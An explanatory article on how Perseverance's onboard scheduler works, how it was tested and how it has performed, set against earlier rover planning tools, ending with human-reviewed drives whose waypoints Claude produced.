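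MAPGEN's clearest contribution was to apply the constraints consistently while people changed the plan. It could do this because the constraints were explicit, and a reviewer would have struggled to recheck more than 100 of them after every edit. It also left people free to concentrate on questions the model did not cover, such as whether the plan would be easy to turn into commands. Bresina and Morris (2007) report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that the mission was still using MAPGEN after more than two years, and that lessons from it influenced the ground system planned for the next rover, Mars Science Laboratory.

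People did much of the remaining checking. Staff had to annotate each finished plan by hand to add commands that MAPGEN did not model, including new commands to deal with worn parts as the rovers aged. They approved the plan at one meeting and the command sequences at another, then inspected the combined sequences before sending them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this manual work could introduce errors as well as catch them.

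When reviewing plans, engineers also sometimes formally waived a flight rule because it was irrelevant in the circumstances, or because the rover was already in danger and breaking the rule would reduce the risk. MAPGEN treated such rules as absolute, so it could not make these exceptions.

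## How does the planner aboard Perseverance decide what the rover does?

The planner aboard Perseverance decides when the rover carries out each activity, when it heats its equipment and when it sleeps. If there is enough time and energy, the planner can also add activities that people have marked as optional. People on Earth still choose the activities and write the command sequences that perform them, much as they did for the 2004 rovers.

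NASA landed Perseverance in February 2021 and began using the planner for routine operations on 5 October 2023. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, record that a 2007 proposal to run CASPER aboard the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity did not win approval. The designers of Curiosity, which landed in 2012, evaluated an onboard scheduler but did not adopt it. Perseverance had a stronger need for one because it had to get more done each sol than Curiosity with mostly identical hardware, according to Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*.

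### Why earlier rovers stood idle

Curiosity followed a fixed schedule, and so did Perseverance until October 2023. A master sequence started each of the other sequences at a set time and also set when the rover heated its equipment, slept and woke (Parjan and Gaines, *In OBP We Trust*, 2024).

An activity that ran over could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, so the team on Earth allowed each activity more time than it would probably need. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) report in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that these margins kept such cancellations to fewer than one in every 100 plans. The margins also left the rover idle when activities finished early. A study found that Curiosity's sequences ended more than 20% early on average, and Parjan and Gaines, citing the same study, give the figure as 28%. At 28%, an activity with a one-hour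 slot would finish after about 43 minutes, and the rover would wait 17 minutes for the next one.

Waiting used energy as well as time. These rovers charge a battery from a small nuclear generator, but being awake uses more power than the generator supplies, so they nap during the day to recharge. The generator also produces less power as it ages, so each wasted hour becomes a bigger problem.

Heating made matters worse. Motors and some instruments must be warm before the rover can use them safely, and how long that takes depends on the temperature at the time. The team had to guess the temperature in advance and guessed low, so the heaters often ran longer than necessary.

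All these cautious guesses fed into the prediction of the battery's charge. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) shows a 19-sol stretch on Curiosity when predicted and actual charge differed by as much as 20%. It also quotes a report from sol 1170, when the planning team dropped plans to empty a rock sample from an instrument and shortened some weather measurements because the predicted charge was too low.

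### What people send to the rover

The planner works from a plan file that usually covers one to three sols. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) lists what an early version of the file contained. The examples in this table are invented.

| Entry for one activity | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Command sequence to run | Photograph the ground around the rover |
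| Expected duration | 30 minutes |
| Permitted start times | 12:30 to 14:30 |
| Cutoff, when the rover aborts the activity | 15:00 |
| Equipment that must be warm | Camera mast |
| Activities it may not overlap | Drives |
| Activities it depends on | The drive must have finished |
| Place in the order of consideration | Fourth |
| Status | Mandatory |

Each activity also has estimates of its power use. For the plan as a whole, people set the lowest charge the battery may reach and the charge it should have at handover, when the next plan file takes over.

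A small change in how people write a dependency can change the rover's whole day. If imaging must follow a drive that the planner can't fit in, a rule that requires the drive to have "finished" means the imaging will never happen. If the rule requires "finished or not scheduled", the imaging can go ahead. Parjan and Gaines explain that the second form keeps one lost activity from blocking all the later ones that depend on it.

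If a rule's condition refers to an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the two before it, the software must treat that condition as false, even when the condition is that the activity has *not* been scheduled. An engineer who read that rule literally would expect the condition to be true.

### Are these activities goals?

The Perseverance team calls its software the Onboard Planner, but Rabideau and Benowitz point out that AI researchers would call what it does scheduling. The Remote Agent itself worked out the turns and camera steps needed for an hour of orbit determination, whereas Perseverance's planner receives a finished sequence for photographing a rock and chooses when to start it. If the sequence fails, the planner cannot devise another way to get the picture.

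However, the Remote Agent's planner also treated a specific activity as a goal if operators scheduled it. Most of Perseverance's activities are goals in that weaker sense, since the planner adds the heating and waking time they need.

Some entries in the plan file are explicit goals. For example, people specify how much charge the battery must have at handover, and the planner finds a pattern of sleep and activity that should leave that much. Another entry requires the camera mast to be warm. So the planner is given a few goals about the rover's condition, while the scientific goals remain with people on Earth, as they did with MAPGEN.

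Hazelrig and colleagues found that people had to learn to state those scientific wishes as constraints. In their view, users "already know what they want", and the hard part is getting them to say so early enough. Smith, however, had argued that scientists on the 2004 rovers worked out their preferences only by discussing options. Both could be right, because Perseverance's team sketches its plans about five to seven sols ahead, so people may have settled most of their preferences before anyone enters a constraint.

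The rover's copy of the plan is a binary file, which people cannot read directly. They read and edit the constraints in a planning tool on the ground, and other software translates them for the rover. Anyone checking the constraints in the tool therefore relies on the translation being accurate.

The narrow task helps operators because they know the rover can do only what is in the file. Hazelrig and colleagues say that operators who plan a drive won't come back to find that the rover drilled a rock instead.

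### One scheduling cycle

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan starts, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer also triggers a new schedule every hour while the rover is awake. Each cycle follows roughly the same steps, which Gaines sets out in a flowchart:

1. The planner reads the rover's current state, including the battery's charge and which activities have finished.
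2. It enters the radio contacts, which it may not move, and any activity that is about to start.
3. It takes the next activity in the order people have set and finds the start times that satisfy the activity's time limits, its dependencies and the other limits on the rover.
4. If the activity needs warm equipment, the planner adds a period of heating beforehand and more heating to keep the equipment warm during use.
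5. It checks the battery, adds the time the rover must be awake, and rules out start times that would use too much energy.
6. It places the activity in the schedule, combines any overlapping heating and goes on to the next activity.

Like the Remote Agent, the planner uses timelines to predict how each state or resource will change. The prototype tested an activity by temporarily adding it to a timeline and looking for conflicts. It only had to try times when something on the timeline changed, rather than every second of the day, because the result would stay the same between those changes. The Remote Agent's testers had relied on the same fact to choose which replanning times to test.

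*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes heating as the most complicated part of the planner. Moving an activity from early morning to noon shortens the heating it needs. This changes the energy it uses, which may change when it can run. Two activities that use the same equipment close together can share one period of heating. Some heating can continue while the rover sleeps, but some requires the rover to be awake. At some times of day the air is warm enough that no heating is needed, and at others it is too cold for the heaters to work.

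The planner simplifies this by assuming that the temperature stays constant within short intervals. Gaines gives 15 minutes as an example, and Parjan and Gaines say 10. The planner also looks up heating times in a table. An earlier version calculated them by repeated approximation, but the team replaced that method because a table lookup always takes the same short time and is certain to finish.

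The planner predicts the rover's charge by starting from the current level and adding up expected gains and losses. Mandatory activities take priority. In the 2017 design, the planner could schedule a mandatory activity even if it would leave too little charge at handover, so people had to check beforehand that all the mandatory activities should fit. The planner could add an optional activity only if it broke no limit and did not displace a mandatory one.

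The planner also enforces an upper limit on the battery's charge. Waldram (2025) explains in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that when the battery is nearly full, the planner keeps the rover awake to stop the battery from charging further. Sending the excess power through resistors would have drained the battery less, so the planner follows the limit as written but loses some of the energy people wanted to save.

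### What the planner gives up by never going back

Once the planner has placed an activity, it does not move or delete that activity for the rest of that cycle. Unlike the Remote Agent's planner, it cannot backtrack, so it can miss a schedule that would have fit every activity.

In a hypothetical case, activity A takes 30 minutes and may start at any time from 10:00 to 12:00. Activity B also takes 30 minutes, but it must start at exactly 10:00 and cannot overlap with A. If the planner considers A first, it will probably put A at 10:00, leaving no room for B. Both fit if it considers B first.

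The order in which the planner considers activities therefore matters a great deal, but the planner doesn't choose it. The team's solution was to have software on the ground look for a good order before the plan goes to Mars. This is hard because an order that works well if the morning's drive ends on time may work badly if the drive ends early. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype that simulated many possible versions of the day and used the results to set the order.

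The team accepted these limits because the rover's computer is slow and shared. Its processor runs at 133 megahertz. Reich and Chien report that it carries out about 133 million instructions a second, while Parjan and Gaines give twice that figure. About 90 programs share the processor, including those that control the motors and monitor for faults. The designers estimated that a scheduling cycle would take under 30 seconds, with an upper bound of 60 seconds.

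Reich and Chien give a formula for how the work grows with the size of the plan. Its fastest-growing term simplifies to

(8 + 128(1 + *p*)³) *n*³

where *n* is the number of activities and *p* the number of heating periods. Doubling the activities multiplies this term by eight, and going from no heating periods to one multiplies it by about 7.6. That explains another restriction. The plan file can hold up to 100 activities from the operators, but the planner considers only some of them at a time, and brings in others as the rover completes the first ones. The group under consideration has to include every mandatory activity, since otherwise the planner might spend the energy that one of them will need.

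Because the planner doesn't backtrack, each part of its calculation has a limit that depends only on the input. Reich and Chien use this to prove that scheduling always finishes. In flight, scheduling has taken six seconds on average. The Remote Agent took about an hour, but it had a slower computer and far more to work out.

Perseverance's planner always produces a schedule, whereas the Remote Agent could run out of time and have no plan. The tradeoff is that the schedule may leave out some activities. This is a better failure for a rover because the rest of the day's work can continue.

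A planner with so few choices is also easier to predict. The ground tools use the same scheduling algorithms as the rover, so operators can see the likely schedule before they send the plan. But Hazelrig and colleagues say that experienced operators expected the rover to save energy by choosing a warmer time of day, and found it "dumb" when it didn't. About nine times out of ten, an activity starts as early as people have allowed, even when waiting would need less heating. Operators who want a noon observation must narrow the permitted times themselves or use a ground tool that does it for them.

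### Changing start times without a new schedule

Even at six seconds per schedule, making a new one for every small delay would slow the rover's other software. A separate program, the Plan Controller, handles small changes. It checks the schedule about once a second and can change when an activity starts, a method the team calls Flexible Execution.

If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller starts it early, which the team calls a pull. If an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller delays it, which is called a push. If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the activity, and the planner tries to reschedule it. The controller also monitors actual temperatures, so it can start heating later on a warm day or heat for longer on a cold one.

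This division resembles the one between the Remote Agent's planner and executive, and it raises the same problem of how to hand over work between two programs that run at once. A start time the planner chooses may pass before it finishes calculating. The planner therefore must not schedule anything new to start within a short period called the commit window. The controller is responsible for activities already due to start in that window.

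The commit window has to be long enough for scheduling to finish, but a longer window wastes time the rover could use. The team built a model to predict how long each cycle would take, so that the window could shrink for shorter cycles. They kept a fixed window because they decided the benefit did not justify the extra code and testing.

Gaines describes a similar compromise over the planner's priority for processor time. At the lowest priority, the planner would respond slowly because other programs would keep interrupting it, but at too high a priority it would delay more important work. The team ranked it just above the software that finds a safe route during a drive, so scheduling can briefly delay the rover's navigation. This was acceptable because Flexible Execution had made new schedules much less frequent. The planner must also wait a minimum time after each cycle before it runs again.

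Flexible heating can cause the rover to skip an activity that has a narrow range of start times. If the equipment takes longer to warm than predicted, the controller may delay the activity past its last permitted start. According to Chien, when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the ground tool now adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. This gives the rover more time to wake and warm up but uses some extra energy.

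In a few cases, operators have to overrule the planner. Waldram gives the example of the small arm that handles rock samples inside the rover. Switching its heater on and off puts extra load on the arm, so operators keep the rover awake between activities when the planner would otherwise let it sleep.

### When a drive ends 20 minutes early

This hypothetical example uses the imaging activity from the earlier table. Suppose heating the mast takes 20 minutes, and a power limit prevents the rover from doing it while driving. The rover must be awake at 15:30 for a radio contact with an orbiter. The drive is scheduled to end at 13:00 but ends at 12:40.

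| | Original schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 11:00–13:00 | 11:00–12:40 |
| Mast heating | 13:00–13:20 | 12:41–13:01 |
| Imaging | 13:20–13:50 | 13:01–13:31 |
| Sleep | 13:50–15:30 | 13:31–15:30 |
| Radio contact | 15:30 | 15:30 |

Under a master sequence, the rover would have waited until 13:00 and then followed the original times. With the onboard planner, the early finish triggers a new schedule. In this example, scheduling and the commit window take one minute, so everything after the drive except the radio contact moves 19 minutes earlier. The imaging can move because its permitted start times begin at 12:30 and the drive it depends on has finished. Because the radio contact stays at its original time, the rover gets 19 more minutes of sleep.

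If being awake uses 120 watts more than being asleep, the saving is

120 × 19/60 = 38 watt-hours

not counting whatever the shorter drive itself saved.

Suppose there is also an optional activity, a 15-minute movie of passing dust devils, which draws 140 watts more than sleeping, including the power to keep the mast warm. That adds up to 35 watt-hours. If the original schedule would have left exactly the required charge at handover, the planner had to reject the movie that morning. Now that there are 38 watt-hours to spare, it can add the movie at 13:31 and let the rover sleep from 13:46.

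If the drive had ended only two minutes early, the controller could have started the later steps sooner by itself, and it could have delayed them if the drive had ended a few minutes late.

### What the rover uses now

The first release, in October 2023, could have made every change in the table but could not have added the movie. The team compared it to an accordion because activities could grow, shrink and shift but stayed in nearly the same order. The main benefit was letting the rover finish early and sleep, which saved energy for later sols. Because the order barely changed, operators could also still tell roughly what the rover would be doing at a given time.

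The second release let the planner reorder activities within constraints that people set, start drives earlier and add optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues say that all the capabilities the operations team wanted were available by May 2024.

Operators leave optional activities out of the ground's energy prediction. That prediction is still too cautious, so counting every optional activity would make many plans appear to use too much power. Operators instead rely on the rover to check whether it has enough energy when the time comes. People approving the plan therefore know which optional activities might run, but not which ones will.

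The planner's code also contains features that the mission decided not to use. Parjan and Gaines had expected the second release to include activities, mainly drives, that expand to use spare energy. By March 2025, Waldram listed those among the features that would stay switched off. Drives can still go further than before, because they start earlier and people allow more time for them, and the drive's own command sequence can stop it if the battery gets too low. The mission also disabled switch groups, which would let the planner choose between a larger and a smaller version of the same activity, and the option to pause an activity during a radio contact. In each case, the mission judged that the benefit would not justify the work of testing the feature and preparing operators to use it.

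Another unused feature would let scientists give a preferred time for an activity as well as a range of permitted times. MAPGEN's users wanted this for the 2004 rovers. Perseverance carries the software for it, but the rover's scientists still have to express a preference by narrowing the range.

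## How was Perseverance's planner tested, and what has its use shown?

JPL tested Perseverance's planner for two years before letting it run the rover day to day. The test campaign began in October 2021, about eight months after landing, and routine use began on 5 October 2023. By then the rover was collecting rock samples that NASA hoped to bring to Earth, so a serious failure would have been far worse than one on Deep Space 1 or Earth Observing One. Chien (2022) writes in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that space missions have needed every available tool to make autonomous software trustworthy, from mathematical proof to operating procedures. Perseverance's team used nearly all of these tools but relied most on ordinary testing.

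### Analysis before testing

The designers proved that the scheduling algorithm always finishes, but the proof doesn't rule out bad schedules or mistakes in the code that implements the algorithm. Chien reports that the team estimated how much testing each candidate algorithm would need and considered those estimates in the design.

The programmers followed coding rules developed for Curiosity and reviewed the code together. They used a static analyzer, a program that searches source code for likely errors without running it. Other tools detected memory misuse during tests of small pieces of the program and measured how much of the code those tests ran.

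It is less clear whether anyone used a model checker on the planner. Parjan and Gaines mention model checking among the methods that Perseverance's flight software developers took over from Curiosity, but they don't connect it to the planner, and Chien doesn't list it among the planner's test methods. Model checking is the check one would most want after the Remote Agent's deadlock, because Perseverance's planner and its Plan Controller also run at the same time and pass work to each other.

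### Why were likely scenarios not enough?

The Earth Observing One team had mostly tested variations of an expected week. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, argue that this would not have been enough for Perseverance because the rover and its mission are much more complex, conditions vary more on Mars than in orbit, and a rover's activities are harder to predict than a satellite's.

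Rescheduling makes the problem worse, because each new schedule can send the day in a different direction. In flight, the planner has made between 5 and 55 schedules a sol, with an average of about 16. If each of 16 schedules could turn out in only two ways, one sol would have

2¹⁶ = 65,536

possible courses, and a three-sol plan would have about 280 trillion.

The team therefore concentrated on testing one capability at a time, such as heating, waking up or handing over from one plan to the next. Parjan and Gaines describe a test of the rules that make one activity depend on another. Activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. Activity D could run once C had either finished or dropped out of the schedule. An engineer sent a command that made A fail. The next schedule omitted C, and D ran, as it should have.

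Another test used a plan of 20 activities and a planner that could consider only ten at a time. One activity's permitted start times had already passed. The first schedule included the eleventh activity on the list, which showed that the impossible activity had not taken one of the ten places.

Explicit constraints helped with these tests because an engineer could work out the right result from the plan file before running a test. The tests were less suited to finding problems that arise only when several capabilities interact, like the three-way timing problem that the Remote Agent's developers had found by luck.

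### Replaying days that had already happened

To test capabilities together, engineers took plans that Perseverance had carried out under the old method between sols 100 and 600 and converted them into plan files for the new software. They also had records of actual activity durations, equipment temperatures and battery charge. Few earlier planners could be tested against such records. The closest precedent was on Earth Observing One, whose team had also waited until the spacecraft was in routine operation.

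The original test program included formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs a simulation many times with randomly chosen conditions. The team dropped it because real plans and data had become available. Reich and Chien add that this testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing, when no such plans or data existed.

Replaying plans from real days was a reasonable use of limited time, but the records contain only combinations of cold, delay and low charge that had already occurred, whereas random tests can produce new ones. The replayed plans also came from only about 500 sols, or roughly three-quarters of a Martian year. Engineers made up for some of this by feeding chosen temperatures into the simulations.

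### Which parts of the rover were real in each test?

| Testbed | Planner | Other flight software | Flight processor | Motors and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Workstation Testset | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Vehicle System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Real |

Engineers used Plansim to try out test cases quickly, then ran most of the official tests on the Workstation Testset, which ran six times faster than real time according to Parjan and Gaines, or eight times according to Reich and Chien. The engineers used the real flight processor mainly to measure performance and to test heating that continued while the rover slept. The Vehicle System Testbed is a rover on Earth that is nearly identical to Perseverance.

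The Remote Agent's team had divided its tests in a similar way. Both approaches could miss errors that depend on exact timing, because most of the tests ran on a simulated processor.

Reich and Chien count 182 test cases and 59 problem reports. Parjan and Gaines, who cover only the first release, count 57 anomalies. For each one, the team either corrected the software or found a way around the problem, for example by adding a flight rule for operators. (The two accounts also differ on how many requirements the tests covered, 139 or 154, probably because they count different things.)

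Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, where the planner has to work closely with other software. When heating continues while the rover sleeps, the main computer must hand control of the heaters to a separate electronics unit. If heating stops partway, nobody knows how far the heat has spread through the equipment. Reich and Chien write that the rover's safety also depends on the planner's connections to sleep and wake control, the battery estimate, radio contacts and fault protection.

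### From half an hour to a whole sol

In July 2022 the team had the planner run camera activities on the Earth rover, and in November it ran a drive. Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023, which Waldram describes:

- In the first, the planner controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing. It started some early or late and stopped one that ran too long.
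- The second added radio contacts, sleeping and waking, and heating both while the rover was awake and while it slept. The activities were still dummies.
- In the third, the planner ran real scientific and engineering activities for an entire sol.

The trials were mainly meant to confirm that the simulation results applied to the actual rover. Perseverance's team could stop between trials and return to a method that worked, whereas Deep Space 1's managers had skipped their easier first test.

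The team then rehearsed the whole process from 2 to 14 August. Staff made a plan, ran it on the Earth rover and used the results to plan the next sol. They did this on days off from operating the real rover, which Waldram says Mars missions have rarely if ever attempted. The rehearsal met all its listed objectives except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which was only a partial success.

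More than 150 staff took a seven-session course with over 10 hours of material. For about six months, a specialist in the planner also joined the people who planned each day and reviewed the results. The team told scientists that the planner could change when an activity ran, but that scientists still controlled what the activity did and the window in which it could run.

### Deciding when a plan is safe to send

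The team at first expected to simulate every important way a day could go before approving a plan, which Hazelrig and colleagues call simulating "the multiverse". In practice, operators simulate the most likely course of the day and deal with problems as they come up. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the constraints leave few realistic alternatives. For instance, the rover uses most of its cameras only in daylight, and three instruments share one mast and its heating.

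That makes daily planning manageable, but it means people approve a plan without checking every schedule it allows. They depend on the constraints, the command sequences and the rover's fault protection to keep an unexpected schedule safe. When Perseverance landed, ground software could check only about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules, and people had to check the others.

Hazelrig and colleagues consider the planner a greater risk than the old method when it entered service, because the old method had decades of use behind it. The mission wrote down what would make it return to the old method, including planning shifts that were still too long and gaps in the simulator's checks. Heating problems needed the least evidence, since the team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

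### Two years of routine use

The first two columns of totals come from Waldram and Chien. The last column comes from the abstract of a talk Chien was to give in October 2026. Its figures are newer but go only to December 2025.

| Total since October 2023 | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
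| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 | Not given |
| Activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | Over 10 |

Perseverance's planner has therefore done far more routine work than the Remote Agent did. The number of scheduling cycles is particularly useful evidence because the planner could have failed in any of them, and each ran under slightly different conditions.

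The mission has sometimes returned to fixed schedules, but never because of an anomaly in the planner. It did so in November 2023, for example, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and disrupted radio contact. Staff also use fixed schedules during software updates and when a serious problem elsewhere puts the rover in safe mode.

This record is strong evidence that operators can work with the planner despite its faults, but it doesn't show how many faults there were. Waldram warns that supporting two ways of working would confuse staff and increase the risk of command errors, so the mission also had a reason to fix or tolerate moderate problems rather than go back.

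### Where did the anomalies arise?

From October 2023 to March 2025, the mission filed 159 reports of incidents and surprises. Waldram linked 25 of them to the new planning system, using a broad definition that included ground tools and procedures. Staff caught far more of these problems on the ground than on Mars.

Six of the 25 involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes 3.5 of them to heating, 1.5 to the planner's flight software and one to a ground process, apparently splitting one incident between two causes. In one of the software cases, an activity never entered the schedule. In another, operators activated a plan by an unusual radio route, which exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the plan file.

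Waldram links the heating failures largely to the data that staff prepare for the planner. Staff use new scripts to prepare them, and people still have to review the output by hand. The data specify how long equipment takes to warm up, so a mistake in them is a mistake in the planner's domain model. Some of the 25 reports also had causes in the ground model, such as a wrong entry for which activities could run at the same time.

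The breakdown has no separate category for waking or fault protection, though both can be hard to distinguish from heating. For example, operators sometimes keep the rover awake for its sample-handling arm, partly because switching the arm's heater off and on could disturb its force readings and trigger fault protection.

Even when nothing fails, the planner can be confusing to use. Hazelrig and colleagues say that the mission still has three inconsistent power models. Workarounds for old hardware and software use up safety margins in ways that users can't see, so the rover sometimes seems not to "obey the laws of physics". Hazelrig and colleagues add that unfamiliar kinds of failure can unsettle experienced operators, who accept these failures because the benefits are large.

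Engineers can find out why the planner made a particular choice. The rover sends down a summary of each schedule with the conditions at the start and end of the calculation. A tool on the ground can then run the same scheduling code from the same conditions and record every step.

### Did the rover get more done?

The most specific evidence is Chien's informal analysis of more than 300 sols from sol 1319 onward, in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully. They added about one activity for every 13 others, or 7.7%.

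Those extra activities are a gain, but the 96% figure doesn't measure how well the planner chooses. When nearly all the activities offered fit, the planner has few difficult choices to make, and operators could probably have offered more. Many of the activities were also short observations of the atmosphere, so 7.7% more activities doesn't necessarily mean 7.7% more science.

The other benefits are harder to measure. Parjan and Gaines report that one early drive went 70 meters further than predicted and freed a sol for other work, but that 20% of the energy saved in the first weeks was wasted because the battery was too full to store it. Chien thinks the greatest benefit is that the rover finishes with more charge, so the mission can skip sols it would have spent recharging. Chien doesn't say how many sols this has saved.

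The builders partly disagree about whether flexible heating suits SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm that searches for organic chemicals. Chien says flexible heating lets SHERLOC work closer to its ideal temperature, which improves the data. Waldram lists SHERLOC as a poor match because its safe temperature range is narrow. Both could be right if the better temperatures came only after operators had restricted when the instrument could run.

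Chien also points out that the planner was scheduling the rover's activities in July 2024 when Perseverance collected the Sapphire Canyon sample, which may preserve signs of ancient life. The planner's schedule allowed the collection to succeed, but scientists chose the rock, and the rover had collected other samples with fixed schedules.

All these results come from people who built or introduced the planner, and none comes from a controlled comparison. The mission could not run a second rover with fixed schedules over the same ground. Comparing Perseverance before and after October 2023 would mix the planner's effect with changes in terrain, season and staff experience. Hazelrig and colleagues say the time people spend on planning has fallen by an hour since the rollout, but it might have fallen without the planner. The planner very likely saves energy, but it is uncertain how much additional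 science the savings produced.

### A route drawn by a language model

The planner decides when a drive starts, but human drivers have normally decided where the rover goes. They study images and terrain data, then mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints produced by Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

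Claude's knowledge of terrain comes from its training and from material JPL supplied, not from a written list of rules like the onboard planner's. It examined orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, criticized and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the language that rover drivers use.

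JPL then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation predicted the rover's positions and checked for hazards along the route. On Mars, Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA's image of the second route marks seven waypoints and shows the actual track very close to the planned one.

The waypoints were explicit goals, even though Claude, a learned model, had produced them. Each one was a place for the rover to reach. People could plot it on a map, simulate the drive and move the point if they disagreed, without needing to know how Claude had chosen it.

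JPL's release says Claude created the route "without the input of human route planners", but according to Anthropic, engineers reviewed it and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, the drivers could see sand ripples on both sides more clearly in pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, so they divided the route more finely there. Someone with only the waypoints and orbital images could easily have missed the problem.

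The rover also protected itself between waypoints. In *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain that in its standard autonomous mode, Perseverance maps the terrain as it drives, steers around obstacles and stays out of zones that human drivers have marked as forbidden. They report that over 90% of its driving has been autonomous, although their breakdown by mode puts only about 75% of the distance in the standard mode. JPL's animation of the 10 December drive shows the rover evaluating alternative paths, so its onboard navigation was active that day.

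Two successful drives show that Claude could produce usable routes under close review, but not how often it would miss a hazard or whether its routes were better than those human drivers would have drawn. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time, but the time saved will depend on how much checking each new route needs.
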